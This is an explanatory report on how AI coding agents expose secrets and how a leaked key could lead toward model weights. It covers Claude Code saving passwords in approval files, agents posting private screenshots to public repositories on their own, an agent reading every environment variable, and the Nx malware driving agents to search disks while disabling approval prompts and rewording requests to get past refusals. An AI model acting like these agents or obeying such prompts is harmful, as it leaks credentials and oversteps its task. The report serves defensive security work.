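# Credential Exposure Through AI Agents and the Risk to Model Weights

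## Secrets, coding agents and model weights: the background

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and call online services. Developers run these agents on the same computers where they keep the passwords and keys for their work, so an agent that can read a project can often read the keys too. Those keys may give access to code repositories (stores of code with its history), cloud infrastructure and, at a company that develops AI models, systems close to the model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a full copy can run the model without its developer. What someone can reach with a leaked key depends mostly on the key's permissions.

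### Secrets and where developers keep them

A secret, or credential, is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may enter. People mostly use passwords. Programs more often use an API key, a long random string that identifies a customer to an online service, or a token, which a service issues with a set of permissions and sometimes an expiry time. Many of these work for anyone who has them, because the service checks the credential but not who is sending it. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, call a token of this kind a bearer token.

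A running program needs its secrets, so the developer has to put them somewhere. Source code is a poor place because developers share, copy and sometimes publish it. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, part of a set of rules for building web services, proposes testing whether the owner could publish the whole codebase at any moment without exposing a credential. A separate configuration file passes only as long as nobody adds it to the repository by mistake, which is easy to do. The rules therefore favour environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Heroku's *Configuration and Config Vars* gives the same advice to customers of that hosting platform. Many developers combine the two methods by having the program load its variables at startup from a small file in the project folder.

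Environment variables make accidental publication less likely, but they can expose secrets to other programs. According to the Linux manual's *environ(7)*, a child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment, so a program that starts another passes on all its variables unless it removes some first. MITRE's *CWE-526*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes how secrets reach programs that don't need them and can end up in messages and log files. Where encryption is not feasible, MITRE prefers a well-protected configuration file, which is nearly the opposite of the Twelve-Factor advice. The Twelve-Factor advice guards against a developer committing the wrong file, while MITRE's guards against a running program reading or printing too much. A coding agent can cause either accident because it both commits code and runs programs.

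Programs also inherit access to files. An operating system grants access by user account, so a program can normally open whatever the user who started it can open. Security researchers call this ambient authority. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts. Under many agent frameworks, an installed skill gets the full privileges of the program that hosts it, with no separate approval for each credential. However, a skill's privileges depend on the product. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's programming interface but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code now also offers isolation as an option.

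### What a coding agent adds

A coding agent has the same access as a text editor but, unlike the editor, can be tricked into misusing it. An agent reads bug reports, documentation, code comments and the source of other people's packages, much of it written by strangers. All of this goes into the model's context, the block of text that the model reads at one time, along with the developer's request. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) observe in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that nothing in the context enforces a separation between instructions and data, which is why instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection) can make an agent leak a secret.

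The agent then acts on what it has read. Jha and colleagues sort coding systems into six levels of autonomy and place the important security changes at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, an agent starts to run commands itself, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine, the build server and connected services. At level 4, the human approves only the finished result, so a flaw can reach shared infrastructure before anyone looks. The same product may work at different levels depending on how its user sets it up. Ganesan (2026) adds in *Agent Authenticator* that agents start other programs that their own safeguards do not observe, and that they work too fast for a person to check each step.

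Claude Code shows how much a coding agent can access by default. In manual mode, it asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it. Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt, so a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Interactive sessions now start in an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Users can also turn on a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what commands can do. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the project folder but can read the whole computer, apart from certain directories. Newer versions can also block access to named credential files, but the user has to configure this, according to the blog Arrange Act Assert.

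*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide to the software that surrounds a model, leaves open whether an agent should be allowed to read a project's own secret files. If it can, injected text can steer it towards them, but blocking access stops some ordinary work. Agents also introduce new secrets. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools. The analysis found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth, a system in which a service issues tokens with limited permissions.

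Finally, most agents send what they read to another company, because the model that chooses their next step usually runs on its provider's servers. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers of Claude Code, and five years for consumers who allow the company to train on their data. Some enterprise customers can arrange for no retention, although Anthropic requires retention by default for its Fable 5 models. Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript of each session on the user's own computer, for 30 days by default. If an agent opens a file of passwords, copies may soon exist both on the provider's servers and in the local transcript, even without an attack.

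### Three kinds of exposure

People use the word "leak" for events that differ a good deal in seriousness:

- A secret enters the model's context. The agent opens a configuration file, the developer pastes a key into the chat, or a program prints a token and the agent reads the output.
- Somebody or some program stores the secret unsafely, for instance in a log, a transcript or a public repository.
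- The secret reaches an outsider, meaning a person or system with no right to it.

Any of these can happen without the others. Malicious software can take a key from a disk and send it away without a model ever reading it. An agent can read a database password, use it to run a test and pass it to nobody except the model provider. Because the provider is a third party, a strict policy would still have the developer replace the password, but a password in the provider's retained records is a smaller problem than one held by a thief. A key in a public repository is available to everybody, but that does not prove theft, and only the records of the service behind the key can show whether anyone found and used it.

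Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the process more finely, into five stages: a secret is introduced into a message or file; copies spread to histories, logs and generated code; something triggers disclosure or misuse; the token authorises an action; and a long-lived token keeps working outside the original session. The first two stages need no attacker, and the trigger may be an ordinary model error. Kenney and colleagues also distinguish between stages when they discuss Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In mid-2024 it disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications, and it advised them to replace their credentials. The disclosure establishes that intruders had access to a secret store, but not that they took or used every secret in it.

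Counts of "leaked credentials" often combine different kinds of events. Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills and found problems in 520, of which 83 were malicious and 437 had problems caused by carelessness. Those 437 skills had 1,371 issues, 1,007 of which came from programs that printed a secret in their progress messages. On an ordinary computer, these messages stay in a terminal window, but agent frameworks feed printed output back to the model. The secret then enters the model's context, where a later question can bring it out. The researchers judged 466 of the 520 skills exploitable after running them in isolation with mock credentials, so the figure measures exploitability in a test rather than actual thefts.

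### The four links to model weights

Between a leaked key on a laptop and a stolen model lie four places, and each requires its own permission.

| Link | What a person needs there | Why the link before may not supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer machine | The ability to run a program under the developer's account, or to steer an agent that already runs there | This is the starting point |
| Code repository | A token that the code host accepts for that repository, with read permission to copy code or write permission to change it | The token on the machine may cover other repositories, allow only reading, or have expired |
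| Infrastructure | A cloud identity whose role permits the action, and often a connection from an approved network | The code host and the cloud provider keep separate accounts, and the code may contain no cloud secret |
| Model weights | Read permission on the particular storage that holds the weights, the right to decrypt them, and a way to move very large files out | A role that starts machines or reads logs need not include any of this |

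In practice, the links can connect, usually because somebody granted more access than a task needed. The repository's history may still contain a cloud key that a developer committed years ago. A build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes code, normally holds its own secrets, so anyone who can change the code may be able to use them. Network access can be as broad as a token's permissions. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, relays a warning about OpenAI's cloud coding agent from Tailscale, whose software joins computers into private networks: "By default, Codex could reach nearly everything in your tailnet", the customer's private network. Tailscale advises giving the agent its own identity and rules. The agent would still have to log in to any machine it reached, but network access removes one of the barriers in the table.

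The evidence for each step of this route varies in strength. Investigators may have observed an attacker taking the step in a real incident, or researchers may have demonstrated it in a test. Often a writer has only inferred it from a connection between two systems. A stolen code token is good evidence that the repository was exposed, but little evidence that the weights were, unless someone can also name the permissions that led from the repository to the weights.

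### Using a model and copying its weights

Most customers of an AI company hold an API key. The key lets a program send text to the company's servers and receive the model's answer, while the weights stay on those servers. Someone who steals the key can run up the owner's bill and perhaps read data stored in the account, but cannot download the model, because the service doesn't offer customers that operation. The company can also count, log, filter and refuse requests made with the key.

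To copy a model's weights, a thief has to read the weight files. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, while a key fits on one line. Copying that much data slows the thief down and gives defenders a better chance of noticing the theft, and running the model afterwards takes expensive hardware. But a thief who has both the files and the hardware no longer needs the developer. Laboratories therefore protect weights against more capable attackers than they would plan for with an ordinary key, and RAND's security levels grade that protection.

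Revocation also works differently for keys and model weights. A service checks a key at every request, so once the owner deletes the key, the next request fails. This does not undo earlier use, and it depends on the owner finding out about the exposure, but it does end the access. A copied model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot disable it. Revoking the credential that opened the storage prevents another copy but leaves the existing one working. Whoever holds that copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests, or pass it on to others.

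### An invented example

Suppose Noor, a developer at an AI laboratory, maintains the software that charts the results of training runs. Her laptop holds two secrets. One is a code token that gives read-only access to a single repository. The other is a cloud key that can start and stop test machines and read one store of test logs. Noor has no permission to access the storage that holds the laboratory's model weights. Her coding agent reads both secrets, and an outsider obtains them.

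With the code token, the outsider can copy the repository and its history, including the laboratory's source code, the names of internal systems and any secret that a colleague once committed. The outsider cannot change the code, and so cannot use this token to plant anything for the build pipeline to run. The token gives no access to other repositories, and the cloud provider does not accept it.

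Exposing the cloud key gives away more access and costs the laboratory more. Its new holder can run machines at the laboratory's expense and search the test logs, which may contain further secrets because programmers sometimes log variables by accident. The storage service refuses a request for the weights, however, because the key's identity has no permissions for that storage. Holding both secrets does not change this, since the code may reveal where the weights are stored but does not grant permission to read them.

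That outcome depends on details that Noor may not know. Test machines often run under their own identity. If an administrator once gave that identity read access to the weights to save time during an evaluation, anyone who can start a test machine may also be able to read the weights. An old key in the repository's history could also give access to them. To judge the damage, the laboratory has to trace what each secret could reach, both through its own permissions and through other identities. Noor revokes and replaces both secrets the same day, but the outsider keeps the source code and the logs, and the laboratory still has to search its access records for the hours between the exposure and the revocation.

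## Secrets that coding agents leave in public code

Developers accidentally published secrets long before coding agents existed, usually by committing a configuration file to a public repository. Agents have added new ways to make this mistake because they create their own files in the project folder and commit code for the developer. In the best-documented case, the software security company Apiiro reported in early November 2026 that Claude Code had saved passwords and keys in a local settings file. More than a thousand public copies of this file on the code host GitHub contained at least one secret, and no attacker had published them.

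### How an approval stores a password

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), if the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule to a settings file inside the project and runs matching commands without asking in later sessions. The rule may be a pattern that covers many similar commands or one exact command. Claude Code saves an exact command verbatim, including any password or token in it.

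Claude Code can save a password that the developer never typed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, gives the example of a developer who asks the agent to look something up in a test database. The agent proposes a command that includes the password from the project's configuration. When the developer approves it, Claude Code saves the password in a second file, which the developer may never have opened. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so Cornelißen concludes that the fault lies in how the program stores approvals and not in the model. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code wrote the full command into a project file by default.

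A password on the developer's own disk is not yet public, and Claude Code tries to keep it private. When it first writes the settings file in a repository, it adds the file to a list of what Git, the program that records a project's history, should ignore on that computer. The list is not copied with the project, so this protection can fail if someone copies the project to another machine. It can also fail if a developer turns an ordinary folder into a repository after the settings file already exists. The list has no effect on a file that somebody has already committed. Git keeps tracking that file, and each new approval adds to it without any warning to the user.

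Apiiro and Anthropic disagree about who commits the file. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file, and the researchers infer that the agent itself often commits it. Cornelißen adds that Claude Code's built-in instructions for making commits warn against including some well-known kinds of secret file but do not mention its own settings file. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said that the cases appeared when "the files were manually created and checked in". The co-author label shows only that the agent took part in a commit that changed the file. A developer may have added the file earlier, or told the agent to commit everything in the folder.

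### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro searched public GitHub and found 104,185 copies of the settings file in 103,617 repositories. To count as a secret, a value had to match a known key format or be a password or token next to the address of a public server, and an AI reviewer had to confirm it. Of the copies, 1,122, or about 1.1%, contained at least one secret. The risk rose with use, because the file grows as it collects approvals. One in ten files above eight kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 below 500 bytes.

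News accounts of the total differ. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, a total of 2,282. InfoQ's total is lower because 1,122 is the number of files, not the number of secrets in them. Those files contained 1,379 distinct secrets, which brings the total to 2,539 when added to the 1,160 found elsewhere.

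| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Extent | Different secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,122 files | 1,379 |
| Older versions of that file, still in the repository's history | 509 repositories | 734 |
| Settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved agent transcripts | 298 shared settings files, plus transcripts | 426 (by subtraction, if the groups do not overlap) |
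| Total | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

More than a third of the 1,379 secrets in current files give direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords. The rest include 43 logins for public servers, 42 tokens for code hosts and the npm package registry, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. The Hacker News reports that 63 organisations, mostly software companies, own some of the files. The most serious finds included a database vendor's administrator-level cloud key and the owner password for a medical-records database. If these worked, anyone who found them in a public file could get into infrastructure without first breaking into a developer's machine.

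Apiiro did not test the secrets, so it is mostly unclear whether they worked. One company that the researchers notified confirmed that its key had been live. The researchers did not say whether anyone had used the secrets. Outsiders had time to find them, because on 2 November every file with a secret was still in the current version of its repository, and half of the repositories had exposed their secrets for at least 217 days.

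Deleting the file would not have removed the secrets from Git's old versions, where Apiiro found the 734 further secrets, or from copies of the repository that other users may have made. The researchers found 211 copies of 74 repositories that contained the same secrets. They therefore advise owners to replace every credential that the file has ever contained before cleaning up. Owners also could not rely on automatic scanners to warn them, because two widely used ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files. Cornelißen explains that scanners look for the distinctive formats of known keys, while a password inside a command can look like an ordinary word.

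### Earlier warnings and Anthropic's response

Users had told Anthropic about the problem more than a year earlier. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), someone filed a bug report in August 2025, and others later reported that the program sometimes failed to add the file to any ignore list. Anthropic's system automatically closed all these reports after 60 days without activity, and no fix followed. The security firm ironPeak warned about agents' configuration folders in *Leaking secrets from the claud* (February 2026).

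The first measurement came in April from the security company Lakera. *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* describes a program that monitored npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and inspected every new or updated package. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained the Claude Code settings file, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. npm builds each package from the contents of the author's project folder. It had no default rule to exclude the settings file and did not warn authors when they published it.

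Lakera's rate of one file in thirteen is much higher than Apiiro's one in about ninety, but the studies counted differently. For example, Lakera included logins for test accounts on developers' own machines, which Apiiro's rule about public servers would tend to leave out. Lakera also found tokens for publishing packages to npm. An outsider with a valid token could release a harmful new version of a package under the author's name and reach everyone who installs it. Lakera did not report that anyone had done so. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* calls the credentials "live", although Lakera describes no test of whether they worked. The npm registry keeps published versions permanently, so authors can stop the exposure only by replacing the credentials.

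Steve Guiguere of the security company Check Point told TechTalks that he expects AI platforms to be "securable, but not necessarily secure by default", with customers responsible for the configuration. For the settings file, that leaves developers to exclude it themselves. Doing so takes a single line, but they have to know that the file exists and may contain a password, and the approval prompt gives them no reason to suspect either.

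Cherny responded to Apiiro for Anthropic on 7 November, on the forum Hacker News. He acknowledged that Claude Code had not filtered secrets out of saved commands and said that the team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this". He added that developers should almost never commit these files, and recommended the automatic mode, which doesn't require users to maintain a list of approvals. When another participant pointed out that the automatic mode could also save sensitive commands, Cherny called this a "good catch". The team was considering a simple secret scan in the program and planned to build prototypes first. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic had set no date.

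### Screenshots that agents published themselves

In Apiiro's cases, the agent wrote down a secret, and either the agent or the developer later published the file. In another case from autumn 2026, agents clearly published the material themselves. The security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that agents had placed more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations, including a frontier AI laboratory that Glow did not name. Some showed secrets or live administrator access.

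Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, traces the cause to a missing feature. Developers often ask an agent to attach before-and-after pictures to a proposed code change. GitHub's command-line program could attach text but not images, and an agent working in a terminal could not drag a picture into a browser window as a person would. Some agents therefore uploaded the pictures to a new public repository and linked to them from the private proposal. Glow reproduced this in a laboratory test, and the agent stated in its recorded reasoning that it made the repository public so that reviewers could see the images.

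The developers had asked for screenshots but had not asked for them to be made public. They were unlikely to notice the exposure because the pictures appeared in the proposal as expected. In 93% of cases the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, so a company that checked only its own repositories would miss it, and most secret scanners cannot read text in images. The images included customer billing records and an internal payments console. Glow published advice on how to check for such repositories. It did not report that the images from the AI laboratory gave access to model weights, and a picture of an internal system does not by itself give access to it.

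### Whether agents leak more than people do

Apiiro, Lakera and Glow each searched for one kind of mistake, so their counts don't show whether agents make leaks more common overall. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting and managing secrets, has the broadest data on that question. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. This is 34% more than in 2024, the largest yearly increase the company has recorded. Keys for AI services made up 1.28 million of the 2025 total, an increase of 81%.

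Public commits grew even faster, rising 43% in 2025 to about 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell by roughly 6%. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during the year, which may have found some secrets that older ones would have missed. The 34% is therefore a good measure of how many more secrets are public, but it is not evidence that the average developer, with or without an agent, has become more careless.

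GitGuardian compared how often secrets leak in AI-assisted commits and in public commits as a whole. It identified AI-assisted commits by the line that Claude Code normally adds to the commit message, naming Claude as co-author. It reports a leak rate of 3.2% for the labelled commits and 1.5% for all public commits. The label is a reasonable sign that the agent took part, but developers can delete it or paste in code from another assistant, so the comparison group probably contains unlabelled AI-written code too.

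A label on a commit also doesn't show who supplied the secret in it. The agent may have copied a key into the code, or the developer may have typed it and let the agent commit the result. Other differences between the groups could produce a gap on their own. From April 2025, labelled commits contained about twice as many lines as the rest, and longer commits have more room for a secret. GitGuardian doesn't give a rate per line, which would be a fairer comparison. People who used Claude Code may also have been less experienced, or have built more applications that need keys for outside services.

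GitGuardian's monthly rate for commits labelled as AI-assisted peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, effectively the same as the human rate. These figures are inconsistent with the annual rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, because a yearly average cannot exceed the highest month. GitGuardian must have counted differently for the two results. Even so, the gap narrowed so much during the year that it is misleading to say, without a date, that AI-assisted commits leak secrets twice as often as human ones.

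GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and suggests that the model or the surrounding workflow improved. But the users also changed, as labelled commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so the later figures cover a far larger group of people. GitGuardian also warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and publish. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub*, contains the stronger claim that the tools doubled the leak rate. The data show a correlation that had disappeared by the end of the year. To establish a cause, researchers would have to compare similar developers doing similar work with and without an agent, or trace each secret to whoever introduced it.

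Some leaks depend on agents in a looser sense, because the files would not exist without them. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for MCP servers and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. It blames popular setup guides, many of which recommend writing keys directly into those files. *The New .env*, from the security company Radware, describes similar finds in the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session. Anyone can read a key in one of these public files, and the key also enters the model's context every session.

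Investigators could tell what a few of the leaked secrets gave access to. In early 2026 GitGuardian detected more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that had become popular within days. One token gave access to all of a healthcare company's corporate documentation. Another credential gave full control of a cluster of servers at a financial technology start-up. GitGuardian's account does not show that an outsider had used these secrets.

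### How long published secrets keep working

Many secrets keep working for years after publication. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. The figure had been nearly 70% a year earlier, so owners had replaced very few of them since then. The 64% excludes the other secrets GitGuardian found in 2022, many of which may never have worked.

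For the same reason, we cannot use the figure to estimate how many of Apiiro's 2,539 secrets were live, but it does make it unsafe to assume that they stopped working with age. GitGuardian emailed developers 2.5 million alerts in 2025, so it had probably warned many owners of published secrets. If an owner deletes the file but does not revoke the key, anyone who has already copied the key can still use it.

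### An agent that read the whole environment

An agent can also expose secrets without publishing anything. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead read all the variables on the machine, including live passwords. The agent later wrote that it had leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions.

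TechRadar tags the article with NordLayer, which sells security software to businesses, and with its product NordLayer AI Scout. The company therefore appears to have supplied the story, and it has a commercial interest in readers worrying about agents. A model's account of its own conduct is also weak evidence unless someone checks it against the logs. Even if the account is accurate, "leaked" may mean only that the passwords entered the model's context and reached its provider. The incident illustrates how an ordinary error can lead an agent to read far more than its task requires, but one story isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

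GitGuardian's report indicates how many secrets an agent might find on a computer. The company analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, a November 2025 supply chain attack in which malicious packages collected secrets from the computers that installed them. It identified 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of them still worked when the company tested them. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so removing it from one file would have left several copies for an agent or a malicious program to read. Of the machines, 59% were automated build systems, where a single secret may serve a whole team.

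## The Nx package attack of August 2025

Nx is a free tool for building and testing large software projects. It has about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published versions of Nx that collected secrets from developers' machines and posted them in public GitHub repositories. The malicious versions also searched each machine for coding agents and prompted them to find files that might contain more secrets. Two days later, someone used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

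Security researchers call the attack s1ngularity, after the names of the repositories that held the stolen data. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, described it as the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for this purpose. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, called it one of the first.

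### How the malicious versions spread

To publish the malicious packages, the attacker needed only one secret, the token Nx used for npm releases. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's post-mortem, how the team lost it. On 21 August the team added an automated check on proposed code changes. A flaw in the check let outsiders run commands with the project's permissions. Somebody pointed out the flaw on X that evening, and the team removed the check from the main version of the code the next day.

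Older branches of the code still contained it. The team had also underestimated the flaw because the check had no access to secrets, according to the Nx security advisory (reproduced in *Embedded Malicious Code* by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre). But the check could start the pipeline that published Nx, and that pipeline held the npm token. The attacker obtained the token this way on 24 August.

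| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:32 | The first malicious versions appear on npm |
| 27 August, 02:44 | npm removes most of them |
| 27 August, about 09:00 | GitHub disables the public repositories that hold the stolen secrets |
| 27 August, 10:20 | npm removes the last two malicious packages |
| 28 August, 16:00, to 29 August, 02:00 | An attacker uses stolen tokens to make private repositories public |
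| Between the evenings of 29 and 30 August | GitHub revokes most of the stolen tokens |
| 31 August, evening | A third wave exposes the repositories of one more organisation |

Most of the malicious packages were available for a little over four hours, and two less important ones for almost twelve. Kurmi's early analysis gave just over five hours for the period of availability. The malicious packages lacked the signed record of origin that genuine Nx releases carried, but npm does not require one to install a package.

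Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. An extension for the code editor VS Code downloaded the newest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor during those four hours could infect a machine. The Nx team's advisory lists AI agents among other programs that may install packages without the developer's knowledge.

### What the malware took

The malware ran automatically on installation and worked on Linux and macOS. Ordinary code in the package copied the machine's environment variables and its GitHub and npm tokens. The malware then used the victim's GitHub access to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the data there in an encoding that anyone can reverse. In *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, its main study of the case, the cloud security company Wiz says the attacker probably chose this method to avoid setting up a server that investigators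 could trace.

The repositories holding the stolen secrets stayed public for about eight hours. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) warned at the time that this was long enough for the attacker and other people to copy them. Wiz later counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets had leaked, including at least one GitHub token each, and more than 2,000 different secrets that researchers had verified. The malware uploaded data only where GitHub's command-line program was installed and working, so an unknown number of other users ran it without a public leak.

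Employers often knew nothing about the leak because the repositories appeared in employees' accounts and not in the company's logs. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations affected by the attack, and most had not heard about it before.

### From stolen tokens to private repositories

GitHub disabled the public repositories on 27 August but did not revoke the tokens in them. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked the next morning, and almost 80% on the evening of the 29th. An attacker therefore still had many working tokens when the second phase began, 31 hours after GitHub disabled the repositories.

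In that phase, the attacker logged in with stolen tokens and switched private repositories to public. Wiz counted more than 190 affected accounts and 3,000 repositories while this was happening, and later raised the total to at least 480 accounts and more than 6,700 repositories. Two thirds of the accounts belonged to organisations, one of which had more than 700 repositories exposed. In the third wave, the attacker used two people's accounts to publish more than 500 repositories from a single organisation.

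The attack is direct evidence of the link from developer machines to code repositories. Investigators saw tokens leave the machines and then saw someone use such tokens to open private code. That code contained thousands more valid credentials, so each exposed repository could give access to other systems.

GitHub's mass revocation cut the share of working tokens to about 5%, but by then the second phase was over. Earlier revocation would have prevented much of it but also interrupted the victims' work. Other services were slower to act. When Wiz published its study, more than 40% of the npm tokens from the first phase, almost 100, still worked. In early 2026, when the TanStack packages were also attacked, supply chain attackers used credentials from one compromised package to compromise the next, according to Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026). Other groups were still using stolen credentials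 months after the theft.

### From a repository to a cloud account

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes one victim, a company that called in Mandiant, Google's incident response business. An employee had opened a code editor with the Nx extension, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. Someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment the same day.

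Two days after the infection, an attacker extracted the credentials of a service account, an account meant for programs, from the company's build pipeline. The pipeline had permission to deploy software to Amazon's cloud. Instead of a stored password, it used temporary credentials that Amazon issued on request once GitHub had confirmed the pipeline's identity. On the third day the attacker requested such credentials. They carried a role with permission to create other roles, which the attacker used to create one with full administrator rights.

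The attacker then read files in the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and made all the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed the attacker's access. Google Cloud does not name the company or mention model weights, but the case shows that an intruder can get from a developer's machine to an organisation's storage in under 72 hours if the build pipeline has more permissions than it needs.

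Nx's main repair was to stop using npm tokens and switch to a system in which npm recognises the project's own build pipeline. This leaves no long-lived publishing token to steal, but it relies on the same kind of trust that the attacker abused in the Mandiant case. Strumpflohner reports that a person now also has to approve each release with a second login factor, and that the team has to approve every pipeline run that an outside contributor triggers. The editor extension no longer downloads Nx to check its version.

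### How the agents responded

The malware looked for the agents Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line tool and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with a prompt to search the disk and list files of interest, and tried to turn off the agent's requests for approval. The malware's own code then copied the listed files. The malware was already running under the user's account and operated the agent as the user would, so this was not prompt injection.

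Most of these searches failed. Wiz found that about half of the victims had at least one of the agents installed, usually Claude Code. Some agents could not run because the account had no credit, the login did not work or the agent still required approval. Others searched only the folder that contained Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the agents helped the malware upload files in fewer than a quarter of cases.

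Refusals also hindered the malware. Claude Code's models refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which also uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. GitGuardian examined 366 systems where the malware had tried to use an agent, and only 95 had produced the list. It attributes many of the failures to refusals, some explicit, and calls this "an unintentional but valuable security control".

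Wiz's figures suggest a smaller role for refusals. The list was missing on 271 of GitGuardian's 366 systems. If agents had refused on a quarter of the 366, refusals would explain about 90 of those cases, or one third. Missing logins, technical faults and other restrictions would explain the rest. For example, Gemini could by default access only the current project folder, and this limit stopped almost a quarter of its searches. The limit did not depend on the model recognising a malicious request, which is an argument for isolating agents as well as training them to refuse.

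Refusal is also an unreliable defence because an attacker can reword the request and try again. The attacker rewrote the instruction during the few hours of the attack, and Wiz found that the wording affected whether models refused. A request to list configuration files can be legitimate, and when it comes from the user's own account, a model has little evidence that someone else sent it. The rates are for the models of August 2025, and newer models may refuse more of these requests, but they are also better at searching when they comply.

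The malware used its own code to take the victim's most important secrets, the environment variables and the GitHub token, so a developer whose agent refused to help could still have lost both.

### Whether the agents made a difference

Ordinary malware could have searched the same files, which is an objection to treating Nx as an AI attack. The agent ran under the same user account as the malware and could open only what the malware could open. The results support the objection too. Wiz found fewer than 100 different valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware uploaded with the agents' help, compared with more than 2,000 secrets in the leak as a whole. Most of the secrets in the 20,000 files were keys for AI services and cloud platforms.

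The later stages did not need the agents either. The second phase depended on GitHub tokens, which the malware copied directly. Google Cloud's summary of the Mandiant case says that attackers used language models to automatically collect credentials, but its detailed account says only that the malware attempted a search with the agent and that the malware itself stole the token. Datadog Security Labs, a monitoring company's research group, reports that the attackers behind Shai-Hulud, a later npm attack, also stole secrets and made private repositories public. They relied on valid tokens and automated build pipelines.

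An agent gives an attacker more flexibility than a conventional search program, whose author has to specify in advance which names and formats to look for. An agent can interpret a general description and judge unfamiliar files. Wiz adds that the novelty of the method may help malware avoid detection, since security software may not treat a developer's usual agent as suspicious. However, using an agent also makes the results less consistent and gives the attack more ways to fail. In August 2025 these drawbacks outweighed the benefits, though most of the failures came from faulty setups and badly directed searches, which attackers can correct.

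Attacks of this kind also appear to be uncommon. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) analysed 405 malware samples that used AI. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by her employer, the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the rest existed only in test environments and a public malware collection. The company reports that its products blocked every sample its customers encountered, using the same methods as for conventional malware. It has a commercial interest in that claim, and a collection of known samples cannot show how much malware went undetected. McBroom also concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs, which does not fit the Nx attack, because AI agents did part of the work during it.

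### Thieves who want the agents' own keys

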